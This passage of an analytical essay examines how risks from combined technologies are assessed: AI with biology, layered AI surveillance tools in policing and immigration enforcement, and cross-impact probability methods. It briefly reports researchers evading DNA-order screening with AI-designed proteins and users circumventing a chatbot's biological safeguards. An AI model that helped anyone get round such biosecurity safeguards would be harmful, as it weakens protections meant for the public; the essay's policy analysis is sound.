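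They found that all three technologies could help automate steps that previously needed manual work or human analysis. The technologies could also create new ways of using a weapon and expose digitised biological data and equipment operating settings to cyberattack. The cyberattack finding shows what the weapon-first approach can find. An assessor who starts from a laboratory robot would probably ask what its owner could make with it, while one who starts from the harm also has to consider an outsider who breaks into a well-run laboratory's computers.

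Brockmann and colleagues warned against exaggerating any of this, because most actors still lacked the expertise to exploit the technologies. They were more worried about governance. They wrote that the treaties and other controls interact with one another much less than the technologies they cover do. They recommended a scientific advisory board for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning these weapons. The 2018 committee had reached a related conclusion from the technology side, that controls based on lists of dangerous organisms would not be enough for what synthetic biology could produce.

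The layout of *Bio Plus X* limits which interactions it can examine in depth. Its main chapter pairs biology with each of three technologies in turn and then compares the results. Biology can combine with one, two, or all three of them, which makes seven possible combinations. Only the three pairings get their own sections, although an automated laboratory that runs on AI already belongs to one of the other four. Brockmann and colleagues also excluded nanotechnology as beyond their scope, though they acknowledged that it met their criteria.

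### Combining the frameworks

By 2020 assessors had several frameworks to choose from, and O'Brien and Nelson (2020), in *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, asked whether any of them could handle AI and biotechnology together. They argued that uncertainties multiply as technologies merge. They set out criteria for judging frameworks, applied three published frameworks to examples involving both fields, and found strengths and limitations in them. They then proposed a hybrid framework.

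If experts can estimate each of two quantities only to within a factor of three, the product of the two could be off by as much as a factor of nine. The interaction between the technologies adds more uncertainty.

A hybrid makes sense if the existing frameworks have different gaps, since one may cover users well and another consequences. But a hybrid mainly combines the questions already in those frameworks. If none of them includes the question of how much one technology changes the effect of another, somebody has to add it, and the experts who answer it will have no better data than before. O'Brien and Nelson's proposal is best read as a better way of organizing expert judgement, and the combined risk still has to be estimated.

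The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, also tried out two qualitative frameworks on two cases at an August 2019 meeting with the National Academies in Geneva. The cases were hypothetical, according to the IAP's *Assessing the Potential Biosecurity Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science*, so the exercise could show whether experts found the frameworks workable but not whether the experts' ratings were right.

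### Widening access and raising the ceiling

AI can change biological risk by helping more people do what specialists can already do, or by letting specialists do what nobody could do before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a workshop of more than 50 experts, calls the first diffusion and the second amplification. Participants mostly associated diffusion with general-purpose chatbots and amplification with specialised programs for designing biological molecules.

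A hypothetical scale shows the difference between widening access and raising the ceiling. Suppose laboratory tasks are graded by difficulty from 1 to 10, and about 10,000 people can manage grade 4 while 50 can manage grade 8. A chatbot that coaches beginners might widen access by increasing the number who can manage grade 4 to 100,000, without helping the 50. A design program that only specialists can operate might raise the ceiling by taking the 50 from grade 8 to grade 9, without helping anyone else.

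If the two tools are connected, a beginner can run the design program by asking the chatbot in plain English. Some of the 100,000 may then reach grades they would not have reached with either tool alone. This gain is an interaction effect. Two accurate trials could miss it if one gave beginners only the chatbot and the other gave specialists only the design program. A developer's capability threshold could also miss it if it covered only one kind of user.

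In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) found that none of the few small studies published by then had assessed how "stacking" chatbots, biological models and autonomous robots changes the risk. They recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities rather than for knowledge of particular organisms, and prioritizing the capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

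The two effects call for different responses. Workshop participants suggested that widely available chatbots should refuse illicit requests more firmly, and that the riskier design tools should get more rigorous oversight. Each measure would do little about the other risk, because a design tool might have 50 specialist users who don't need a chatbot, while 100,000 people might use a general assistant.

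The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is mainly about AI-enabled biological tools, so it bears more on the ceiling than on access. The Defense Department requested the report, which is meant to be used alongside the 2018 framework. It also covers how AI could help reduce biological risks, whereas the 2018 committee only briefly explored computational defences. One chart compares what the tools add in two applications, one of which needs more complex design than the other. According to the chart, current models have limited ability to predict how an organism causes disease.

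A shortage of data is a likely reason. The National Academies explain that biological models learn from experimental results, and that AlphaFold had about 200,000 experimentally determined protein structures to learn from. Pannu and colleagues describe a lack of data on biological function, as opposed to sequence or structure, as a barrier to further progress. If they are right, an assessor watching for a higher ceiling should probably watch the datasets as closely as the models.

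The 2025 committee also chose not to recommend blanket restrictions based on hypothetical future risks. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia researcher's post, the committee preferred an "if-then" approach, in which officials decide in advance what they will do if a particular development occurs. This suits a risk that depends on bottlenecks, because officials can monitor each one. It works less well for combinations, because someone has to think of a combination before officials can plan for it.

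The workshop's other main subject was evidence. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. Participants wanted faster testing, and they wanted it to cover whole systems because users switch between models and chain tools together. They also favoured several layers of defence: safeguards on models, checks by companies that supply biological materials and services, and better detection and response.

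Layers help less when a single cause can make them all fail, as with the ambulance service's dispatch system and telephones. The Federation gives BioWatch, a US programme for detecting airborne biological agents in cities, as an example of a weak layer. Natural microbes often set off false alarms, which undermined trust in the system.

The Federation's report is limited as evidence. It summarises a one-day discussion, mostly without saying how many people held each view, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, funded it. It also describes many of the most consequential pathways to harm as still speculative.

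### When every part passes its own check

*Toward relational biosecurity* (Holko, 2026) goes further by treating the connected system as the thing to assess. In AI-enabled biology, a capability often comes from a chain of datasets, models, laboratories and people. Most safeguards check one link, so every link may comply with its own rules while the chain produces something that a reviewer of the whole would have rejected. Holko calls this compositional risk. For example, two companies could each manage the risks of their own models sensibly, and neither would see what happens when a third party combines the models.

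Part of the argument rests on an analogy with research on miniature models of human organs. Each model can be quite accurate alone, but when researchers connect them, the results become very sensitive to scale, timing and flow rates. The analogy makes it plausible that connections matter in AI systems too, but it isn't evidence of how often they create danger. Connecting models might also make a system less capable, since errors accumulate. Holko acknowledges that empirical demonstrations of the paper's main example are still emerging.

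The remedies are more concrete, and include recording where information came from as it moves between tools, validating results across systems, watching for patterns of activity across the chain, and passing on uncertainty along with results. If three models work in sequence, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. When each passes on its answer without its uncertainty, the person at the end sees only the last model's 90% accuracy.

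Holko's own account of the problem suggests that nobody is well placed to do this monitoring, because the companies, universities and suppliers involved each see only part of the chain. A domain authority could have the legal power to ask all of them for records, but it would face the same difficulty as the financial supervisor dealing with a foreign AI developer.

### Reviewing a model before anyone builds it

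Developers of biological AI models add most safeguards after training, if they add any. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 such models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Many developers are academics with few resources for this work. They often publish a model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model or monitor its use.

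Hanke and colleagues therefore propose a review before development begins, and they think the funding stage is a good time to do it. Such an early review is more feasible for biological models than for chatbots. Developers often build a biological model for one purpose they know from the outset, whereas a chatbot's dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them.

The proposal has five steps. The first determines whether a model needs review. Reviewers then assess its risks, assess its benefits, combine the two assessments, and recommend safeguards in proportion to the result. A model needs review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability or if they plan to train it on sensitive data about disease-causing organisms. For the data condition, Hanke and colleagues rely on a proposed five-level classification, and any data above the lowest level triggers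 review. They expect only a small fraction of models to need review.

Some safeguards are possible only if review happens early. For instance, developers can leave sensitive data out of training, which in several models has reduced performance on tasks relevant to misuse while preserving overall function. If a model is openly available, however, other people can undo this by retraining it on the missing data.

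Hanke and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Experts may disagree about what a developer can "reasonably" expect. Academics would have to flag their own projects, which might cost them funding. Slow or inconsistent reviews could push work to places with less oversight. The proposal also has no scoring system yet, and nobody has tested it on real projects. US policy was also unsettled when they were writing. A 2024 policy had recommended voluntary review for some computational work, but a May 2025 executive order called for its revision or replacement, and the new version had not yet appeared.

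The proposal is weakest on combinations of technologies. Hanke and colleagues note that linking biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories increases the concern, but their risk criteria concentrate on the model itself: what it could do, how easily others could modify it, how open it would be, and whether it would surpass existing models. AI agents appear among the criteria only because they might help someone retrain a closed model. A model that looks harmless but would be useful when combined with other tools might never trigger a review. Even if it did, the reviewers would have to guess about tools that may not exist yet.

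### Side by side

O'Brien and Nelson's subject was the frameworks themselves, so they are not in the table.

| Assessment | Started from | Interactions named | Left out or covered briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2018 | Synthetic biology | Biological techniques with one another; synthetic biology with five outside technologies | AI as a separate technology; attackers' intentions; benefits; crops and the environment |
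| Brockmann and colleagues, 2019 | Biological weapons | Biology with AI, robotics or additive manufacturing; digital laboratories with cyberattacks | Nanotechnology; separate sections on three or more technologies together |
| National Academies, 2025 | AI tools for biology | AI with biological design, for both harm and defence | General-purpose chatbots, which are not its main subject |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | AI and biology together | Chatbots with specialised tools; chains of tools | Estimates of how large the effects are |
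| Holko, 2026 | The connected system | Models with other models; safeguards with one another | Measurements of any interaction |
| Hanke and colleagues, 2026 | A planned biological model | A model with sensitive data; a model with later modifications | Other tools that people would use with the model |

The two older assessments overlap a good deal. Both the 2018 committee and SIPRI discussed automation and additive manufacturing at length, even though one group started from a technology and the other from a weapon. The 2026 work focuses mostly on AI and hardly covers additive manufacturing. The year of an assessment seems to have influenced which technologies it covered at least as much as its starting point did. The starting point had more effect on what the assessors noticed about each technology. The 2018 committee described bottlenecks in detail, and the SIPRI researchers did the same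 for gaps between treaties.

Since then, the most evidence has emerged on the interaction with automation. Pannu and colleagues cite general AI models that could direct laboratory robots without being trained to do so, and Hanke and colleagues describe biological models working with AI agents and automated laboratories in rapid cycles of design and testing. Another example is the University of Wisconsin-Madison's system for engineering proteins. These examples come from legitimate research, so they show that the combination speeds up work, but they don't show how much it would help an attacker.

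Chatbots have also started to make specialised tools easier to use. Developers have connected them to software for designing proteins and other molecules, according to Pannu and colleagues. In spring 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reported that AI coding agents had matured in ways that lower barriers to computational biology. These advances help with work on a computer, but the Federation's participants stressed that laboratory work still depends on equipment, materials and practical know-how that text alone does not supply.

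Hanke and colleagues report that researchers have used AI-designed proteins to get past software that screens DNA orders, although the software could be patched and the designs were not active enough in the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a report by Anthropic that users had also circumvented its chatbot's biological safeguards, including some that block access from certain regions. Anthropic identified them as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. When ordinary researchers have reasons to evade a safeguard, many breaches will be of little concern, which makes a dangerous one harder to spot.

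As of the latest assessments, scientists had not achieved several of the feared capabilities. They had fully realised and validated only one of the examples that Pannu and colleagues listed in May 2025.

The absence of an attack would be weak evidence of which assessment was right. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, the chance of five years without one would be 95%. At 2%, it would be 90%. Even at 12%, the figure for both technologies together in the invented table at the start, five years without an attack would be slightly more likely than not. Assessors who want to know whether an interaction is real therefore have to look at earlier steps, such as whether beginners with several connected tools can complete tasks they could not complete with any one of them.

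## AI and surveillance, assessed both ways

Police and immigration officers already combine surveillance tools, and some have had to explain in court how they did it. That makes surveillance easier to study than biological weapons, where assessors mostly have to guess how tools would work together, but the evidence on surveillance comes from only a few cases.

### What each tool contributes

Suppose a shop camera records a thief whom nobody recognises. Face-recognition software converts the image into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists made from stored photographs, such as police mugshots. A close match may give the police a name. A number-plate camera nearby may have recorded the thief's car, which police can trace to its registered owner. Phone-location records can place a phone at the shop and later at a house across town. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information,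 can supply the past addresses and names of relatives of whoever lives there.

Language models now read some of the surveillance material that people used to have to read. The US Department of Homeland Security uses one to summarise online tips for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses.

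ICE can draw on most of the other tools too. Cushing (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, quotes the news site 404 Media on a leaked document that lists phone-location data and face-recognition apps among the tools available across the agency. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that ICE also wants to load records from the data broker LexisNexis into a system made by Palantir, which builds software for combining data. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, describes court records from Maine on how ICE's files can feed screening by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that controls the border.

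### A face among fifty million

An invented example shows how much more useful two weak tools can be when combined. Police search a database of 50 million people for a match to a blurred picture of an offender. The software wrongly matches one in every million people it compares with the picture, so the search returns about 50 wrong candidates, plus the offender if he is in the database and the software recognises him. Even then, a detective who picked one of the 51 at random would have about a 2% chance of being right.

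Phone-location data alone does worse. If one person in 10,000 had a phone near the scene, that makes 5,000 people in a population of 50 million, and picking one of them at random would be right about 0.02% of the time.

Now suppose the police keep only those face candidates whose phones were near the scene. Each of the 50 wrong candidates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, so on average one innocent person passes in every 200 searches. The offender also passes if he carried his phone, and in that case a sole remaining candidate is almost certainly him.

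The two tools' separate chances of identifying the person in the picture add up to about 2%, but together the tools have a more than 99% chance, so the interaction effect is about 97 percentage points. An assessor who tested each tool alone would correctly report that neither could identify the person, but would badly understate how much privacy that person had lost.

The near-certainty can mislead, though, because if the offender isn't in the database, anyone who remains is innocent. Police who ran 10,000 such searches would end up with about 50 innocent suspects, each of whom would look like a near-certain match.

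The calculation also assumes that a person whom the software wrongly matches is no more likely than anyone else to have been near the scene. That is often false. Brothers look alike and may live on the same street. Software may also confuse people of the same ethnic group more often, and members of a group often live near one another. Suppose that one in 50 of the wrong candidates, instead of one in 10,000, had a phone near the scene. On average, one wrong candidate would then remain, 200 times as many as before, and the detective would be left with an innocent man and an offender who look alike and were both in the area.

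### What the face-recognition tests measure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, runs the best-known tests of face-recognition software. It reports two error rates for database searches. The false negative rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate. Requiring a closer resemblance reduces false positives but makes the software miss more people.

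The best face recognition algorithms are very accurate. NEC's missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of one search in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). A competitor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), reports that it came first in most of NIST's latest scenarios, including a search of 12 million people, and that it has cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. IDEMIA wrote that summary, but NIST ran the tests.

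These rates are far better than the one in the example. With a clear portrait and a strict threshold, a face search alone would nearly always be right, and location data would add little. The interaction effect is therefore largest for poor pictures, which would count as failures in a test of the software alone.

NIST mostly tests face recognition on good photographs. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) relied mainly on 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST (2021) searched mugshots against a single mugshot of each of 12 million people, and also tested the effect of ageing with photographs taken up to 18 years apart. An officer photographing a frightened person on a dark street will usually get a worse image. NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms of the time produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others.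 Vendors have improved since, and IDEMIA says it is in the top tier for fairness on false positives.

NIST also distinguishes two ways of using the software. In identification, the software returns only candidates above a set threshold. In investigation, there is no threshold, and a person examines a list of the most similar faces. An investigative search therefore produces candidates even when the offender is not in the database. The algorithm's score does not measure what the examiner does with the list or what a detective then does with the examiner's choice.

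### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act restricts how police use the technology, however accurate it is. It already bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as software that compares every passing face with a watchlist. It allows three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can begin before applying for approval, but they must apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans anyone from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

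The Act allows searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. Once its delayed high-risk rules apply, police will in most cases have to seek approval within 48 hours.

These limits concern one technology, and police can sometimes get the same result in another way. Suppose officers want to know who attended a demonstration. Scanning faces as people walk past would normally be illegal. Recording the crowd and searching the faces that evening would fall under the weaker rules, which forbid untargeted searches but allow searches connected to an offence. Getting a list of the phones that were present would not be biometric identification. Data-protection and other laws would still apply to the phone records, but someone assessing only compliance with the biometric ban would not look at those records.

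### Starting from the people watched

Data-protection law comes closer to a domain-organized assessment, because it starts from the people whose information an organisation uses. EU police forces must carry out an impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. In 2017, European data-protection authorities adopted guidelines that list nine signs of high risk, including the matching or combining of datasets. Combining two datasets can therefore help trigger an assessment even if neither would raise concern by itself. The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment is narrower in this respect, because it covers one AI system at a time.

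A required assessment can still be a poor one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The force had written an impact assessment, but it assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. The force's policy left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

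Oversight reviews can find problems that software tests don't cover. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law-enforcement agencies. All seven had begun using face-recognition services without requiring staff training, and staff had run about 60,000 searches under those conditions. Even software with no measurable bias could have led to bad arrests, because nobody had made sure users knew what a match meant.

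### From a week of location records to two hours

US courts have also approached surveillance from the citizen's side, through the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In each case, the court asks whether police have intruded on something people reasonably expect to keep private. If so, the police normally need a warrant.

Until recently, US courts assessed whether people had a reasonable expectation of privacy separately for each item of information. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people give up that expectation when they hand information to a bank or telephone company. In 1983 it allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper, since anyone could have watched the car on public roads. On that reasoning, combining a thousand harmless observations would also be harmless.

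In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected that conclusion for phone location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over a week of one suspect's records, which showed roughly where his phone was about 100 times a day. The Court held that this was a search, because the records together gave a detailed picture of his life. Weekly visits to a clinic over two months, for example, suggest a course of treatment in a way that a single visit may not. The Court also considered that following someone for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, and people could rely on that. Phone records removed that obstacle and let police trace the past movements of anyone, including people they had never suspected.

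The Supreme Court took this further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police learned almost nothing from witnesses and security cameras except that he seemed to be talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to report the phones inside a chosen area. Google found 19 within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Detectives picked nine of these and received two hours of their movements, then asked for three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area straight afterwards.

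This is the filtering from the invented example applied to real people, and it exposed bystanders. The two-hour records included trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. The Court replied that even brief monitoring can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the privacy concern comes from police access to a database of everybody's movements, however little of it they take. It added that if six hours were exempt, an officer could get around the limit by asking for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

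The vote was 6–3. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the lower court.

In each case the justices considered only one kind of record, and neither case involved face recognition or purchased data. In both, police had compelled a company to hand over the records, so agencies that buy location data from brokers can argue that neither ruling applies to them. Outsiders know little about such purchases. In September 2026, US intelligence agencies published their first report on the commercial data they acquire, and Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement.

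### The raid in Woodburn

A lawsuit in Oregon has produced the clearest public account of a combined system. On 30 October 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers around the town of Woodburn, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). Immigration lawyers reached only five, and all five won their release. One detainee, whom court papers call M-J-M-A-, sued. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the officers' sworn testimony and the judge's assessment of it.

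The officers used an app called ELITE, which one of them compared to Google Maps. It marks people with an "immigration nexus", a term that could cover anyone who has ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including naturalised citizens. Palantir supplies the app, and 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that it shows a file on each person with a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. According to the testimony, the app's leads were generally "not accurate".

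Officers acting on intelligence from their Portland office went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich". They sent random number plates to a colleague, who checked them against a database. When a man got into a white van, they found that its registered owner was on a target list and followed it without confirming who was driving. An officer later photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", then somebody else when given a second photograph. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE had told members of Congress that the app's result was definitive and should outweigh a birth certificate.

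The tools were similar to those in the example of 50 million faces, but the officers used them differently. In the example, a person becomes a suspect only if the face search and the location data both point to that person. In Woodburn, the officers treated each weak result as a reason to go on to the next step. Suppose that 60% of the leads on a map are correct and that a car's registered owner is driving it 70% of the time. The chance that both hold is only 42%. When the two face searches gave different names, the officers should have taken that as evidence that the app could not identify her.

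ICE officers may make an arrest without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country illegally and is likely to escape before they can get one. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that officers in Oregon had a pattern of making such arrests without assessing the likelihood of escape, and he ordered them to stop. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Its lawyers had argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director already told officers to assess and document that likelihood. The ruling is preliminary and mostly concerns warrants. One agent also testified to verbal orders for eight arrests a day, so pressure to make arrests may explain the pattern as much as the software does.

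### What officials had assessed beforehand

DHS had assessed parts of this system. In its inventory entry for the map, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, it first presumes that the app is "high-impact", a category that brings extra safeguards, and then concludes that it isn't. It reasons that the app's AI is a language model that only extracts addresses from documents such as warrants, and that officers review the leads before acting. This may well be correct as a description of the language model, but it leaves out how often the leads were wrong, what officers would do with a map of them, and what happens when they add number plates and face scans.

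DHS rated the face-recognition app high-impact. Its inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, gives 20 May 2025 as the date ICE began using the app. When DHS published the inventory eight months later, in late January 2026, the entry still listed testing, the impact assessment, operator training and an appeal process as in progress. White House rules gave agencies until April 2026 to complete such checks, so the delay did not necessarily break them. According to the entry, ICE did not test the matching models, because CBP owns them and NEC supplies them. NEC's good results at NIST are therefore evidence about the matching software but reveal very little about ICE's use of it.

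Privacy officials had a chance to assess the system as a whole. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, cites an internal analysis that concluded the app needed a privacy impact assessment. Officials decided that existing documents were sufficient, including one about an older enforcement database. That document could describe what the database held, but not what changes when an officer can search it by pointing a phone at a stranger. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, adds that the app can draw on other agencies' immigration and criminal records.

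The pattern is wider than these two apps. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found that DHS made heavy use of the process for exempting systems from the high-impact category. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Each local force would bring its own cameras and records, so the number of combinations would grow much faster than the number of apps DHS has to list.

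### When police trust the match

Face recognition has also led to wrongful arrests in ordinary policing. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The New York Times reported that an examiner had used a still from the shop's security video to search a database of 49 million photographs, with software that included an algorithm from NEC. The search returned an old driving-licence picture of Williams. Detectives put it in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

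The software made an error, and the investigators made another by treating the line-up as independent evidence. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing him with the same video was likely to choose him too. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

New York police made a similar mistake in 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. Facial recognition software had returned several possible matches, and the victim chose his photograph from a line-up, although she had described a man about eight inches shorter. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time, the New York Times reported. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

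The Washington Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025. The true number is unknown but probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition. We also can't calculate an error rate without knowing the total number of searches.

### The case for combining the tools

Trevis Williams's case supports the argument, often made by police, that more data can protect innocent people. A detective who had checked Williams's phone records before arresting him would probably have dropped him as a suspect. Witnesses also make mistakes, and the Innocence Project counts such mistakes as a factor in more than two-thirds of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. A combined search may well be fairer than relying on a witness's memory of a stranger, provided that the police treat each result as a filter and look for evidence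 against the match.

The tools also help police solve crimes. Without the geofence, the Virginia police might never have found their robber. The Supreme Court accepted that such data can help with hard cases, though it noted some uncertainty about how often. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The system compares passers-by with a limited watchlist, and officers speak to people before deciding whether to arrest them. DHS argues that Mobile Fortify spares officers from checking several systems and helps them protect victims.

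These arguments are strongest on accuracy, which is only part of the problem. Police could use a system that never misidentified anyone to track who attended every rally and clinic in a city, and an assessment that counted only wrong matches would not measure this danger. Proponents can reply that warrants and limits on use address it better than weaker software would, and *Chatrie* partly supports that reply. But a warrant requirement works only if police have to ask someone for the data. In July 2025 Google began storing location histories on users' phones instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer provide them in response to geofence warrants. This protects the privacy of bystanders near a bank robbery, but it also makes the robber harder to find.

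## Cross-impact analysis with probabilities

Cross-impact analysis relies on experts' judgement because a new combination of technologies has no past outcomes to consult. Experts estimate how likely each of several events is, and how likely it would become if one of the others happened. A calculation then shows what these estimates imply for the events as a group. The experts only have to consider two events at a time, which makes the method practical. This is also its main weakness, because it can miss risks that arise only when three or more events combine.

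### From a card game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer began cross-impact analysis in 1966 with a card game called Future, which they designed for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company (Gordon 1994, *Cross-Impact Method*). The company gave away thousands of copies for its 100th anniversary. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, which came mostly from Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. A player rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over and read how it affected other events, for example by making one 10% more likely and another 15% less likely. By the end, the cards were sorted into events that had happened and events that hadn't.

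Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but sometimes the best move was to invest in another event that would make it more likely.

In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the game on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer could play it many times with new random numbers each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The share of games in which an event happened became its new probability, which accounted for the influence of the other events. Analysts soon applied the method to more serious subjects, including the future of Rhodesia, which the US Central Intelligence Agency studied.

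### Gordon's procedure

An analyst first reads the literature and interviews experts, then lists the events, usually between 10 and 40. The results will omit any influence left off the list, so it still matters whether the assessor starts from a technology or from a domain. Someone who starts from a new AI model may list ten things the model could do and leave out a shortage of nurses, which a hospital regulator would probably include.

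Experts then estimate the probability that each event will happen by some future year. They can assume that none of the other events will happen, in which case the calculation adds the others' influence. Or they can take the other events into account, in which case the calculation mainly tests whether the estimates are consistent with one another. Gordon calls the second approach more elegant. A group that hasn't agreed on one approach could easily count some influences twice.

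Next the experts fill in a cross-impact matrix. Each row stands for an event that they assume has happened, and each column for an event that it may affect. In each cell they write the new probability of the column's event.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.25, and the experts think this would rise to 0.60 if a certain other event happened. The program converts both figures into odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

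- before: 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33
- after: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50
- odds ratio: 1.50 / 0.33 = 4.5

If one event raises another's probability from 0.25 to 0.60, it multiplies the second event's odds by 4.5. The program therefore multiplies those odds by 4.5 whenever the first event happens in the simulation. It uses odds because multiplying probabilities can give impossible results. Going from 0.25 to 0.60 multiplies the probability by 2.4, and if an earlier event had already raised the probability to 0.50, multiplying by 2.4 would give 1.2. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 gives a probability of 0.82.

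The program also needs this event's probability when the other event does not happen, which follows from the experts' other answers. Suppose the other event has a probability of 0.40, and this event has a probability of 0.25 overall and 0.60 when the other happens. Futures with both events then account for 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 of the 0.25. The remaining 0.01 has to come from the 60% of futures in which the other event doesn't happen, so this event's probability in those futures is only about 0.017. Experts who saw such a drastic fall might well want to change one of their answers.

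The program then simulates the future as follows:

1. It picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event happens.
3. It multiplies the odds of the other events by the ratios for this event happening or not happening.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event, and then starts a new run.

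After many runs, the analyst can adjust one uncertain estimate and see how much the results change. If they barely change, there is little point in arguing about that estimate. The analyst can also test a policy by changing the probabilities it would directly affect and comparing the new results with the old.

### What a policy test returns

Gordon illustrates such a test with invented estimates for five events in the chemical industry, assuming that government intervention in innovation is certain to increase.

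| Event | Initial probability | Stated probability if intervention increases | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Computers do much of the research | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| The industry expands into textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Each simulated result lies about halfway between the initial probability and the stated one, probably because the program processes events in random order. In about half of the runs, it determines whether returns decline before it reaches government intervention, so intervention can no longer affect that outcome. The average of 0.20 and 0.40 is 0.30, close to the simulated 0.29.

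An analyst who tests a policy this way will therefore report roughly half of the effect that the experts described. Halving the effect would make sense if the order within a run represented order in time and either event were equally likely to come first. But the experts were not asked about timing, and they may have meant that the full effect would follow.

### Limits that the estimates must respect

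If experts estimate each event with the others in mind, their estimates constrain one another. Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60. Those add up to 110, so both must happen in at least 10 futures. Both can happen in at most 50, because n happens in only 50. Of the 60 futures with m, between 10 and 50 also have n, so the probability of n given m, P(n|m), must lie between 10/60 ≈ 0.17 and 50/60 ≈ 0.83.

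The general rule comes from splitting the futures with n into those that have m and those that don't:

P(n) = P(m) × P(n|m) + P(not m) × P(n|not m)

Rearranging gives:

P(n|m) = [P(n) − P(not m) × P(n|not m)] / P(m)

We don't know P(n|not m), but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of P(n|m), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

[P(n) + P(m) − 1] / P(m) ≤ P(n|m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

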